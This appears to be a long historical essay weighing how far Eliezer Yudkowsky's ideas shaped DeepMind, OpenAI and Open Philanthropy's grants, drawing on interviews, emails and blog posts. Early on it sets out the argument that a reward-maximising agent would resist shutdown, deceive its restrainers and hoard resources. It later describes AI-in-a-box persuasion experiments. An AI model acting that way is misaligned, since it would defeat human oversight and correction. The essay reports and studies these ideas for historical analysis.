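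In 1996, four years before the institute existed, Legg wrote a master's thesis on Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method for finding any pattern that a computer could produce. The method considers every program that could have generated the observed data and gives more weight to shorter programs. Marcus Hutter, Legg's doctoral supervisor, combined it with decision theory to define AIXI, an ideal agent. At each step, AIXI uses the weighted programs to predict what would follow from each possible action, then takes the action with the highest expected reward over time. Nobody could build AIXI, because it would need infinite computing power, but it gave Legg a precise definition of a perfectly intelligent machine.

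A definition like this can lead someone to worry about safety even if they have never read a blog on the subject. Suppose an agent has no hostility toward anyone but is trying to get as much reward as it can. If someone switches it off, it gets no more, so an agent that understands this will try to prevent it. It may also deceive people who want to restrain it, and gather more resources than its task needs in case someone interferes later. According to the chapter summary of Mallaby's book, Legg ended his 2008 thesis with this argument.

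Yudkowsky had been making similar arguments for years, so Legg may have learned some of this from him. They moved in the same circles, and Legg had once worked for Webmind, a start-up founded by Ben Goertzel. But two people who study powerful goal-seeking machines could also reach the same conclusion separately. The $10,000 prize for Legg's thesis rewarded work he had already done, so it is better evidence that the institute admired him than that it had influenced him.

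Legg's 2011 interview on *LessWrong* shows how far he agreed with the institute about a year after co-founding DeepMind. The interviewer was sending AI researchers a list of questions about risk. Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered disease close behind. Asked how likely a badly designed AI was to cause human extinction, he put the chance of extinction within about a year of human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and said that nobody had a good estimate.

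Legg was less sure about recursive self-improvement, the idea that had impressed Tallinn. He expected the people who built a human-level AI to make it much more capable before it began improving itself. Self-improvement could then be very fast, he said, or diminishing returns on computing power could make it impossible.

Legg and the institute disagreed most clearly over what to do. The institute's position was roughly that researchers should work out how to make AI provably friendly before trying to build AGI. Legg saw a "chicken and egg issue", because researchers did not agree on what intelligence was or how a human-level AI would work, so they could hardly prove that one would be safe. He thought some theoretical questions were worth studying, but that abstract analysis would stay shaky until people understood AGI more concretely.

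This gave DeepMind a reason to exist even if Legg accepted nearly everything Yudkowsky said about the danger. If safety research needs real systems to study, a worried researcher should help build them. A commenter under the interview objected that understanding a system isn't the same as building it, and that researchers could check a range of designs for safety before trying any of them. The objection is fair, but it assumes people can tell which designs are safe without much experience of how they behave. Legg doubted that they could.

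Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, also saw in 2011 that warnings about AI could backfire by speeding up its development. He thought people knew too little about the risk, but worried that if large companies or governments began "to secretly panic", the result might be an arms race.

His answers don't mention Yudkowsky, although he wasn't asked who had influenced him. He answered questions framed in the institute's terms on a site Yudkowsky had started, which suggests he took the community seriously. millicosm says he was a believer long before he met Hassabis. He seems to have come to the institute's subject largely on his own and then found its members useful to know.

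### Thiel as donor and critic

At the 2009 Summit, Vassar moderated a panel with Thiel and Yudkowsky and asked the speakers when they had realised that they wanted to change the world. According to The New Atlantis, Thiel answered that he had known from a young age that he wanted to be an entrepreneur. He said that once he found out about the Singularity, the expected point at which smarter-than-human machines transform the world, it was natural to get on board and "save the world". Yudkowsky said that once he knew there was a problem, it had never occurred to him not to.

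The two answers sound alike, but Thiel's is vaguer. He didn't say who had told him about the Singularity, or whether he thought AI would endanger the world or save it. An investor could support the institute because he feared superintelligent machines, or because he wanted them built and wanted clever people thinking about them. Conference panellists are also likely to say what suits the audience, especially when they have helped pay for the event.

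Thiel's decisions about DeepMind are more consistent with seeking a return than with worrying about AI risk. According to the *LessWrong* review, he had decided by late 2012 not to invest more because the company had become too expensive and too mainstream. The reviewer found the second reason bizarre for 2012. It would also be an odd reason for someone whose main aim was to make AI safe, because if more people were starting to build AGI, he would have more reason to keep his influence over a company whose founders cared about the danger. Tallinn, who was worried about AI risk, invested in the later rounds.

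Thiel once sat beside Yudkowsky talking about saving the world, but has since turned against him. In lectures in San Francisco in 2025, he reportedly named Yudkowsky as an example of the people who would halt science. Yudkowsky's demands had also changed by then, and he was asking governments to stop the largest AI projects.

Blame can be evidence of influence just as credit can, because both imply that a person's actions had an effect. Blame is also unlikely to be flattery, and Thiel had no obvious reason to do Yudkowsky a favour. His remark was slightly awkward for him, because he had helped to pay for the organisation that made Yudkowsky known.

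But critics have reasons to exaggerate. A warning about people who want to stop science is more exciting if those people are powerful, and audiences remember one famous name more easily than a long list of officials and committees. Calling someone an example of a movement is also a weaker claim than saying he caused it. Thiel may have picked Yudkowsky because Yudkowsky states the case for stopping more bluntly than anyone else, even if most people who want to slow AI down have never read him.

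Crediting Yudkowsky with the DeepMind introduction implies that he helped AGI arrive sooner, whereas Thiel complained that people like him would stop it. Both could be true, because the same essays and conferences could have drawn in some people who wanted to build AGI and others who wanted to prevent it. Neither claim shows which group gained more from him.

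## Sam Altman's 2023 remark and the founding of OpenAI

Altman gave Yudkowsky more credit than Tallinn or Mallaby did. On 3 February 2023 he wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had, in his opinion, "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". In the rest of the post, which Smoking Robot reproduces, he explained that Yudkowsky had stirred up interest in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding when AGI was far outside the Overton window (the range of views that people can voice in public without losing standing), and had been "critical in the decision to start openai".

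According to *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023), an unsigned blog's copy of a press feature, Altman also tweeted around the same time that Yudkowsky might someday "deserve the Nobel Peace Prize" for his work. The feature combines this with the remark about accelerating AGI, so the exact wording is less certain than that of the 3 February post.

The two men don't seem to have known each other well. In December 2022, after Altman had apparently called him a hero, seriously or not, Yudkowsky wrote in a Twitter exchange with Altman that as far as he could remember they had never met, and that he was curious "what other heroes" Altman had in mind. In February 2023 Altman posted a selfie with Yudkowsky and the musician Grimes, and TIME's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023) called the two men an unlikely pair.

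### Faster AGI or more interest in AGI?

Altman made two claims that are easy to confuse: that Yudkowsky sped up AGI, and that he got people interested in it. Suppose a student reads Yudkowsky's essays in 2010 and goes to work on friendly AI at his institute. One more person is now interested in AGI, but AGI may arrive no sooner. It may arrive a little sooner if she joins DeepMind instead, or later if she campaigns for a moratorium. So the interest Yudkowsky created supports the claim about speed only if enough of his readers went on to build AI, and built it faster than the people who would otherwise have had their jobs.

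The hardest part to believe is "than anyone else". Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and former chief scientist, did technical work on AI of a kind that Yudkowsky never did. Altman runs the company that released ChatGPT, so he is a candidate too. Yudkowsky can come first only if he gets credit for what other people did after reading him. But by the same rule, some of that credit would go to I. J. Good, who wrote about self-improving machines long before Yudkowsky did.

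Altman can speak first-hand about his own interest in AI, but he was curious about it before he was famous for it. *Machine intelligence, part 1*, his blog post from early 2015, describes his time as a student in Stanford's AI lab. His undergraduate adviser had become excited about machine intelligence again because brain research suggested that a single algorithm might explain all of intelligence. Yudkowsky probably didn't create Altman's general curiosity about AI, but he may have turned it into an interest in AGI.

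Altman is not known to have funded DeepMind, so he was probably repeating what he had heard about its funding. He may have heard it from Thiel, whom he described in a 2015 email as "very involved" in Y Combinator, the start-up accelerator Altman ran at the time.

Altman's claim about OpenAI deserves more weight because he helped make the decision to found it. It is also easier to check, since he wrote publicly about AI a few months before he proposed the project, and a lawsuit later made many of his emails public.

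### What Altman believed in early 2015

Altman published two blog posts on machine intelligence in 2015. He opened the first by calling superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Dataconomy's *Y Combinator’s Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015) dates the second to the week of 6 March.

His argument is close to the one that had persuaded Tallinn. He said a superhuman machine could wipe people out while pursuing some other goal, just as a person washing his hands kills bacteria without wishing them harm. He also thought that recursive self-improvement could make progress look slow and then suddenly "go vertical", although he allowed it might be too gradual for people to notice.

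Altman didn't name Yudkowsky in either post. He recommended the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* he called the best thing he had seen on the subject. But Bostrom ran the Future of Humanity Institute, which had sponsored *Overcoming Bias*, and *Superintelligence* discusses Yudkowsky's ideas. Altman could have taken in a good deal of Yudkowsky's thinking without reading any of the essays.

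The second post, *Machine intelligence, part 2*, has more direct connections to Yudkowsky. In it, Altman thanked seven people for reading drafts of both posts, especially Dario Amodei. The seven included Luke Muehlhauser, then the executive director of Yudkowsky's institute, and Holden Karnofsky, who had questioned Tallinn about the institute in 2011. So Altman was showing his arguments to people who knew Yudkowsky's work well, though he may have wanted their corrections more than their opinions.

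Altman also mentioned the "AI-in-a-box thought experiments" as a reason to doubt that safeguards would work, arguing that humans would always be the weak link. In these experiments, an AI shut off from the outside world tries to persuade a human gatekeeper, the only person it can talk to, to let it out. Yudkowsky made the idea well known in the early 2000s by playing the AI himself in text conversations with volunteers. He wanted people to draw the same lesson from it that Altman did.

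These posts make it likely that Yudkowsky had influenced Altman by March 2015, at least through other people. They are much weaker evidence that Yudkowsky influenced the decision to start OpenAI, because Altman came to a different conclusion in them, that governments should regulate superhuman AI. Regulators would watch for groups that were close to building it and inspect what companies' systems could do. Past a certain point, developers might have to work on computers with no network connection and have a person approve each round of self-improvement. Altman also wanted governments to give plenty of money to groups that followed the rules, especially those doing safety research.

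In June 2015, the Future of Life Institute's *Sam Altman investing in AI safety research* compared the institute's own grants with a figure of $100 billion for research into AI's potential risks, about ten thousand times the size of its programme. The institute also joked about running advertisements for Altman as president. By then, Altman had already suggested something else to Elon Musk.

### Why they started OpenAI

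Altman emailed Musk on the evening of 25 May 2015 to say he thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. In that case, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He asked whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI", with the technology belonging to the world through some kind of nonprofit. Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the exchange from the court record.

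The email contains a short argument for building AGI:

1. AI may be dangerous enough that people would want to stop it.
2. Nobody can stop it.
3. It matters who develops it first.
4. Google would be a bad choice, so someone else should try.

Altman didn't state the first step, that AI is dangerous, but he would hardly have spent time considering whether to stop AI if he thought it harmless. Yudkowsky most plausibly influenced this step, because he had argued for years that AI was dangerous and Altman had recently defended a similar view in public. Altman needed the other three steps to reach his conclusion. Without them, the danger is a reason to regulate AI, as he had proposed in March, or to ban it, as Yudkowsky later proposed.

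A month later Altman gave Musk a fuller plan, which appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. The mission would be to create the first general AI and use it to give individuals more power, which he called "the distributed version of the future that seems the safest". Safety would be a "first-class requirement". He proposed five people to govern the project: himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. None came from Yudkowsky's institute. Altman also suggested holding back his planned letter on AI regulation until the project was under way.

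In November he told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before the organisation released any technology that might compromise "the safety of humanity". This is good evidence that he took the danger seriously, because he wrote it in private, about rules that would bind his own researchers. Musk's objections were to the organisation's structure, as OpenAI pointed out when it published his reply.

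Around OpenAI's launch, Altman and Musk told the journalist Steven Levy why they had founded it. *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), a critical post on Slate Star Codex, a blog popular with rationalists, quotes that interview. Musk explained his reasons again in April 2026, when he testified in his lawsuit over OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit form. *Takeaways from day 1 of the Elon Musk and Sam Altman trial* (Gold, Delouya and Maruf, 2026) reports what he told the jury.

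| Date | Who was speaking | Reason given for OpenAI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 December 2015 | Altman, in a draft of the announcement | To benefit humanity without having to make money, and to keep AI from belonging to a few people | *OpenAI Email Archives* |
| December 2015 | Altman, to Levy | To make AI available to everyone, so that no single entity becomes vastly more powerful than people | Slate Star Codex |
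| 27 April 2016 | Musk, answering a press question by email | To stop any one company or person from controlling AI | *OpenAI Email Archives* |
| 20 September 2017 | Sutskever and Greg Brockman, to Musk | To make the future good and avoid an "AGI dictatorship" | Internal Tech Emails |
| 28 April 2026 | Musk, in court | To balance Google, because its co-founder Larry Page cared too little about AI safety | Gold and colleagues |

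The statements all show that OpenAI's founders worried about who would control AI. They contain less about AI escaping everyone's control, which was Yudkowsky's main concern. This is unsurprising in the announcement, because Musk wrote that its whole purpose was to attract talented researchers, and talk of extinction would have put many of them off. Recruitment is harder to use as an explanation for the private emails. In February 2016 Musk told Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and he feared that it would win.

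### Was Yudkowsky "critical"?

Nobody mentions Yudkowsky in the released emails from 2015, which is weak evidence against Altman's claim. The emails became public because of a dispute over OpenAI's structure and money, so they are a poor sample of what its founders read or talked about. Altman and Musk were writing about salaries and board seats, and because they both already thought that AI could be catastrophic, they had little reason to discuss where that belief came from.

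Musk's testimony doesn't settle the question either. He told the jury that he "came up with the idea" for OpenAI, as well as its name. Altman's email of 25 May reads more like a proposal to Musk than a reply to one, although they may have discussed the idea before. The Decoder's *Elon Musk calls himself a fool for giving OpenAI $38 million* reports that the judge later barred further discussion of existential risk, so there was little chance of learning more about the origin of the founders' fears. *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) reports that the jury rejected Musk's suit in May.

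Altman could be right in two ways. Yudkowsky may have been critical because he helped convince the founders, directly or through Bostrom and others, that AGI was possible and dangerous. This fits the record from 2015 well. Or Altman may have meant that Yudkowsky helped DeepMind, and that DeepMind's success, once Google owned it, provoked Altman and Musk into starting a rival. According to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*, the emails also show that Altman worried about Google developing AGI.

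Yudkowsky's help to DeepMind earns him less credit for OpenAI than it seems to, because only part of his effect on DeepMind carries over to OpenAI. Suppose, for illustration, that he raised DeepMind's chance of becoming a serious company by 10 percentage points, and that OpenAI had a 90% chance of existing if DeepMind succeeded and a 40% chance if it didn't. He then raised OpenAI's chance of existing by 10% of the 50-point difference, which is 5 percentage points. He could be "critical" in this way only if he had a large effect on DeepMind and DeepMind had a large effect on OpenAI, and his part in DeepMind's funding was probably small.

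The evidence therefore favours a modest version of Altman's claim. Yudkowsky probably helped create the worry that made AGI seem too important to leave to Google, but the plan to build it before Google did came from Altman and Musk.

### Thanks, mockery or a defence of OpenAI?

The remark would mean something different if Altman was joking. *Open AI Dangerous Technology* describes it as "rubbing salt in a wound" and suggests that, on one reading, Altman was trolling Yudkowsky. In April 2022, Yudkowsky had announced that his institute's new aim was "Death With Dignity", because he no longer expected humanity to survive. It was at least unkind to tell him after that that he had done more than anyone to bring AGI closer, and Altman must have known he would not take it as praise.

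Smoking Robot also took the post as an attack, writing that Altman had "fired back" after Yudkowsky blamed people like him for the coming disaster. This is less likely given the timing, since Altman wrote the post in early February and the podcast appearance the newsletter had in mind seems to have come later that month. However, Yudkowsky had been publicly gloomy about AI companies long before then.

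But a tease can still be true, and Altman worded this one more carefully than a joke requires. He marked the main claim as his opinion, supported it with examples, and included himself among the people Yudkowsky had interested. At least one of the examples also fits what Altman wrote eight years earlier, when he had no reason to tease Yudkowsky.

Altman may also have meant that speeding up AGI was a good thing. OpenAI made a case for this in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a statement from the same month. It sorts possible futures by whether AGI arrives soon or late and whether it then improves slowly or quickly. Many at OpenAI thought the safest of the four combinations was for AGI to arrive soon and improve slowly. They thought an early start would make coordination easier and a slow takeoff more likely.

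One common reason for expecting this is the supply of computer chips. If researchers work out how to build AGI while powerful chips are scarce, the first system can improve only as fast as companies can get more of them. If they work it out twenty years later, the system may have enormous data centres to use at once. On this view, someone who made AGI arrive earlier may also have made its arrival less abrupt, so it would be sensible to suggest them for a peace prize.

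Altman had said something similar in an interview before GPT-4 came out. In *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, he said it was better to release a weak, imperfect system and improve it a little each year than to surprise society with a powerful one. He cited COVID as evidence that people can adapt to enormous changes faster than he had expected.

This doesn't justify going as fast as possible. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* objects that a company that wanted society to adjust would release one system, then wait until people had adapted and safety researchers had learned all they could from it before releasing another. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November 2022 and by February was helping Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot. The objection is strong because the benefit of early release comes from the time between systems, and competition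 was shortening that time.

Wright (2023), in *Sam Altman, aspiring savior*, finds a different defence in Altman's 2015 post, where Altman wrote that ideal regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys". Wright concludes that Altman thinks the race can turn out well if a good person wins it, and that he considers himself one. This would explain how Altman could fear AGI and also thank Yudkowsky for hastening it. Wright objects that fast progress causes harm whoever is ahead, because society has less time to deal with lost jobs and misuse of the technology.

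Altman's remark was probably sincere about Yudkowsky's influence and a little mischievous in tone. The defence of building AGI early best explains why he could present that influence as an achievement. But he didn't always give Yudkowsky the main credit. Asked in May 2023 what he had learned from his mentors, he named Musk, who he said had taught him what is possible in difficult areas of technology, according to Fortune's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman credits Elon Musk* (2023). This doesn't contradict the February post, since Altman could have learned ambition from Musk and worry from Yudkowsky, but he would have needed both to start OpenAI.

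### Did worrying about AI make things worse?

Yudkowsky regards OpenAI's creation as a catastrophe. On a podcast in early 2023, he recalled crying alone late at night after its launch. He had thought that humanity had chosen this, and that "we will not have more grace, not even here at the very end". If Altman is right that Yudkowsky was critical in the decision to start OpenAI, Yudkowsky helped to cause the event he grieved over.

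His reaction is poor evidence on that point, because he could have been just as upset about a company he had nothing to do with. It does show that he didn't want the credit. OpenAI's founders took his warning seriously but did what he thought it ruled out.

Critics of OpenAI's launch argue that it started a race, and Tallinn similarly says that it helped to end Hassabis's plan to pause and work on safety. The emails give this some support. Altman heard on the day of the launch that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to his researchers, and OpenAI soon raised the founding team's salaries by $100,000 each. Two months later Musk wanted to "redouble our efforts" and fill the company with a sense of urgency.

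OpenAI's founders also heard the objection early. In January 2016 someone sent Musk the Slate Star Codex post, which warned that publishing AI research could increase the danger. Sutskever summarised its argument for the others: if AI improves suddenly, and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, then openness helps an unscrupulous person with enough computers to build the unsafe kind. He replied that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to AGI, and Musk answered "Yup". The founders accepted part of the argument from Yudkowsky's side and changed their plans for publishing research, but they didn't reconsider whether to build AGI.

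A broader claim, attributed to the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen, is that concern about AI risk helped create both DeepMind and OpenAI. This is easier to defend than Altman's claim because it doesn't depend on Yudkowsky personally. It would still be true if Legg had become worried through his own research and Altman through Bostrom's book. But it does require that the founders were really concerned, and weren't just pretending to fear AI to make their products sound powerful.

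*Is the AI doomsday narrative the product of a Big Tech*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the concern was genuine. Its evidence includes private conversations and statements from before the companies were successful. It also notes that the heads of Microsoft, Meta and Amazon mostly dismiss extinction risk, although they would gain from the same publicity. Altman's 2015 posts support this argument well, because he had no AI company to advertise at the time. His emails to Musk support it slightly less, because he was trying to recruit a man he probably knew was worried about AI.

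One reply to Nielsen's claim is that someone would have built these systems even if no one had feared extinction, because so much money was already available for AI. Altman noted in 2015 that neural networks were already doing better than he had expected, and large companies had noticed too. In early 2016 Brockman listed what researchers whom OpenAI had hired or wanted to hire could earn elsewhere. Facebook had verbally offered one of them about $1.25 million a year and was paying another $800,000.

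But this shows only that somebody would have developed AI, not that OpenAI or anything like it would have existed. Facebook and Google could pay researchers well without trying to build AGI as soon as possible. And if OpenAI made its rivals move even two years sooner, people had two fewer years to work out how to make the technology safe.

Others reply that the founders were better than the alternatives, because without DeepMind and OpenAI, AGI might have come from a trading firm or an advertising company whose leaders had never thought about the danger. Having founders who had thought about it would be a gain if their concern lasted, but the forum post that defends their sincerity also reports that Altman and others have started to play down extinction risk as investors put more pressure on their companies. Even a careful founder can do less good if starting a lab makes everyone else develop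 AI faster.

Musk now seems to accept part of this criticism. He told the editor of *The Economist* in July 2026 that he had backed OpenAI to offset Google's hold on AI. According to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026), he said that founding OpenAI, and Anthropic's later split from it, had sped up the race he had hoped to slow down.

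## Donors and founders who credit someone else, or nobody

Quoting only people who credit Yudkowsky would not show how unusual Tallinn and Altman are. This section looks at whom people in similar positions name when they explain their interest in AGI or their fear of it. The comparison includes Holden Karnofsky, who recommended large grants to Yudkowsky's institute after years of criticising it, and the company founders Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis, Dario Amodei and Ilya Sutskever.

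Karnofsky's case is the best documented because he wrote down his reasons before and after he changed his mind. He heard about Yudkowsky's ideas in 2007, at about the same time as Tallinn. Tallinn was convinced within a year or two, but Karnofsky took about eight years.

### Karnofsky's case against the institute

In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, Karnofsky recalls that people who later joined the effective altruism movement told him about Yudkowsky and the institute. He found the subject fascinating and accepted that a powerful AI would not necessarily share human values. But he felt unqualified to judge the argument, so he looked at who endorsed it. Hardly anyone with relevant expertise did, and he assumed the experts had good objections they weren't bothering to publish. In June 2010 he wrote on the charity evaluator's blog that AI carried enormous risks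 but that the institute was not a strong opportunity for donors (GiveWell, 2010).

In 2012 Karnofsky published a long critique of the institute on *LessWrong*, where its supporters would see it. He had three main objections to its argument.

He first asked readers to imagine that the institute had built an AGI whose goals it believed it had proved friendly, and that 100 of the most intelligent and experienced people had checked the proof. He still put the chance of catastrophe above 90%, because the proof might contain a mistake or rest on a bad definition of safety. Cryptographers still make both kinds of error after decades of practice, and nobody could test this theory before the world's safety depended on it.

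Karnofsky's second objection was that the institute ignored the difference between a tool and an agent. Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, but it doesn't drive the car. An agent would do the same calculation and then act on the result. Karnofsky thought AGI could work like Google Maps, which would make it much safer and leave little need for a theory of friendly goals. Yudkowsky had already argued that even a machine that only answers questions needs goals, because it has to decide how to think. Karnofsky found this vague, since ordinary software does calculations without having goals.

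Karnofsky also thought the institute's scenario depended on too many specific assumptions, especially a sudden jump to AGI. He thought more specialised AI might first change the world so much that any theory written in 2012 would be useless. He had made this point to Tallinn the year before. The two had discussed "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut down an AGI if it behaved unexpectedly, and Karnofsky compared some of the institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet was in use.

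The rest of the critique was about the organisation. Someone had stolen $118,803 from it in 2009, when its annual budget was $541,080. Supporters had cited Peter Thiel and Ray Kurzweil as impressive endorsers, but Karnofsky could find no public statement in which either man agreed with the institute's specific views. After watching both speak at Singularity Summits, he suspected that they disagreed with the institute and might be supporting it for the sake of the Summit or because they liked ambitious technology in general. He was guessing about Thiel's motives, but he made the guess at the time, and it fits Thiel's later decisions about DeepMind.

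Karnofsky had read most of the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of essays on rationality, and disagreed with very little in them. He said he had never dealt with Yudkowsky but did "greatly enjoy his writings". He admired many of the essays that Tallinn admired, yet still advised donors not to give.

### What changed his mind

Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on machine learning. They gave him the impression that most of their colleagues either had not thought about the institute's concerns or avoided the subject for fear of looking unserious. This removed his main reason for doubt, since experts' silence is evidence against an argument only if they have examined it.

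Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014. Karnofsky had skimmed it before its release and thought its message was very similar to the institute's, though clearer and more careful. He expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. Instead, it attracted a great deal of favourable attention, and Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, agreed that there was a "value alignment problem", meaning the problem of giving an AI goals that match human values. Karnofsky did not find the critics persuasive, and none of the AI researchers among them used his argument about tools.

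A conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015 settled the matter for Karnofsky. The physicist Max Tegmark, who organised it, explains in *The Scouts* (2025), an episode of the podcast The Last Invention, that AI researchers and the people worried about AI hardly talked to each other, and each side thought the other crazy or reckless. He invited both, and Sutskever, Musk, Bostrom, Yudkowsky and DeepMind's founders came. After hearing reports of the meeting, Karnofsky concluded that the strong counterarguments he had assumed experts were holding back did not exist.

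Karnofsky's change of mind is close to a natural experiment. He had known the argument since 2007, and by his account it changed little before 2014, but then a different person was making it and other people responded differently. He therefore owed it to Yudkowsky and the institute that he learned of the idea early, but the reception of Bostrom's book convinced him. We can't tell from his case whether Bostrom succeeded because he wrote more clearly or because he was at Oxford.

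Karnofsky credited some of the change to progress in the technology rather than to anyone's advocacy, although Yudkowsky had been arguing with people like him about agents for years. Karnofsky learned more about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn rewards, and thought it might make agents easier to build than tools. Deep learning also produced systems whose reasoning was hard to inspect, so he became less confident that people could check a tool's work.

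Karnofsky may have simplified the story a little. In June 2014, shortly before Bostrom's book came out, he had already written that his best guess was that AI risk needed more attention and that he hoped to make it a priority. So the book's reception may have confirmed a change that was already under way. *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016) includes a shorter version of his account. He published it on 6 September 2016, the day MIRI announced a grant from his organisation. He had good reason to explain himself carefully, since he had once told donors not to give to MIRI.

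### What Open Philanthropy credited MIRI with

Karnofsky's organisation was Open Philanthropy, which grew out of GiveWell. He left in April 2024, and it is now called Coefficient Giving. Its first grant to MIRI was $500,000, which MIRI (2016) called the largest it had received so far. Open Philanthropy's long explanation of the decision was more favourable to MIRI than Karnofsky's personal account.

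| Who receives credit | For what | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Views on value alignment that Karnofsky heard about in 2007 | Karnofsky's account |
| MIRI | Writing about value alignment in depth from 2001, and making the problem clearer and better known | 2016 grant page |
| MIRI | Conversations that contributed to Open Philanthropy's decision to investigate AI risk | 2016 grant page |
| Bostrom | A clearer version of the argument, whose reception changed Karnofsky's mind | Karnofsky's account |
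| The effective altruism community | Recognising the problem early and helping to get it taken seriously | Karnofsky's account |

The people who made the decision said only that the conversations "contributed", but that is still a causal claim. Yudkowsky probably deserves most of the credit for the early writing, because his institute was only about a year old in 2001. Open Philanthropy added that MIRI had not been the first to discuss the risks of AI.

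Open Philanthropy was much less impressed by MIRI's research. MIRI submitted five recent results for review. Four technical advisers, including Dario Amodei, and eight outside academics helped to assess them, and one staff member spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research programme. They judged the total output comparable to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. Open Philanthropy decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year, which would have met much of MIRI's funding needs. The judgement did not apply to Yudkowsky's own research, because the reviewers had asked for work by newer staff, and he was not an author of any of the four papers they listed.

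The $500,000 was partly a reward for past influence. Open Philanthropy's advisers and decision-makers generally agreed that MIRI should get some money in recognition of its early work on value alignment. Open Philanthropy's other stated reasons included attracting more researchers to the field and thanking MIRI's staff for the time they had spent on the review.

Open Philanthropy wrote on the same page that it believed MIRI's undiplomatic way of talking about value alignment had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem, or afraid of being associated with it. If so, MIRI may have delayed Karnofsky's own change of mind, even if it was the first to tell him about the idea. For years he took researchers' lack of interest as a sign that the argument was weak.

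Open Philanthropy increased its grants anyway. In 2017 it announced $3.75 million over three years, enough to cover about half of MIRI's budget (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support*, 2017). The main reason was that a highly regarded machine-learning researcher had very favourably reviewed MIRI's work on "logical induction", a method of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that are too hard to check. Open Philanthropy gave another $2.65 million in 2019 (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support*, 2019).

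Karnofsky's organisation gave Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, about $6.9 million across the three grants, roughly four times what MIRI credits Tallinn with giving. Yet Tallinn says that Yudkowsky brought him into the subject, while Karnofsky mainly credits other people and events.

### Whom the company founders name

Musk recommended Bostrom rather than Yudkowsky. On 3 August 2014 he tweeted that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was "worth reading" and that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons (Pasick, 2014, *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*). He also suggested James Barrat's *Our Final Invention*, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over?*. He didn't say that either book had changed his mind. He had invested in DeepMind before *Superintelligence* came out, so that book can't explain why he first became involved with AI.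 At the Puerto Rico conference five months after the tweet, where he could have heard Yudkowsky's arguments directly, he promised $10 million for research on making AI safe.

Hassabis traces his interest in AI to his childhood. He told the Academy of Achievement that he learned to program at about eight on his first computer, a ZX Spectrum. One of his first programs played the board game Othello well enough to beat his younger brother, and it amazed him that a program could keep working on a problem while he slept. In a conversation published by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), he also mentioned science fiction and *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter's book about minds and formal systems, which he read as a teenager. Yudkowsky is three years younger than Hassabis and can't have been the source of this early interest. But an early love of AI doesn't explain Hassabis's later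 views on its dangers, which he could have learned about from Legg or many other people.

The best evidence about what drew Amodei to AI comes from his sister Daniela, who co-founded Anthropic with him. She remembers that he first became interested in it in college after reading Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, according to a profile that Readwise reposted. Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* describes him as caring almost entirely about mathematics and physics before that. Legg also credits Kurzweil, though for an earlier book, so Kurzweil may have interested founders of two leading AI companies in the subject.

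This is Daniela's memory, not Dario Amodei's own statement, and it doesn't establish where his worry about AI came from. He certainly knew the institute's arguments by 2016, when he was reviewing its papers, but that doesn't mean they persuaded him. The people in this comparison also knew each other. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, so their accounts are not independent.

Less than a year before OpenAI's launch, Sutskever spent three days at a small conference in Puerto Rico that Yudkowsky also attended. He probably heard the case for worrying about AI from someone who believed it. His attendance doesn't show who first interested him in AGI, or whether anything he heard there affected his decision to help found OpenAI.

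None of these men denied that Yudkowsky influenced him. Someone who talks about his first computer may just be answering a question about his childhood, and a tweet recommending one book doesn't list everyone who influenced its author. Still, Hassabis and Amodei apparently came to AI by other routes, which makes it harder to believe that the leading companies exist mainly because of Yudkowsky.

### Influence that passes through Bostrom

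Karnofsky, Musk and Altman all pointed to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. If Bostrom took some of the book's argument from Yudkowsky, a reader could be convinced by one of Yudkowsky's ideas and sincerely credit Bostrom for it.

There is some reason to think this happened, because the book discusses Yudkowsky's ideas and Karnofsky found its message very close to the institute's. But similar arguments can have a common source, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky could both build on Good's earlier idea of self-improving machines. A reader who credits Bostrom may therefore owe something to both Yudkowsky and Good.

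Yudkowsky's circle could also pick up ideas from Bostrom. The people who introduced Karnofsky to the institute also pointed him to *Astronomical Waste*, a short essay in which Bostrom argued that reducing existential risk was the most promising way to do good. Anyone who came to the subject through that circle could have absorbed Bostrom's reasoning along with Yudkowsky's, and might later remember only Yudkowsky.

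How much credit Yudkowsky deserves for the book's effect depends on what Bostrom would have written without him. He deserves a lot if he supplied ideas Bostrom would have missed, or helped create an audience ready for them. Bostrom's own contribution is easier to see, because he got AI researchers to listen when the institute had failed to.

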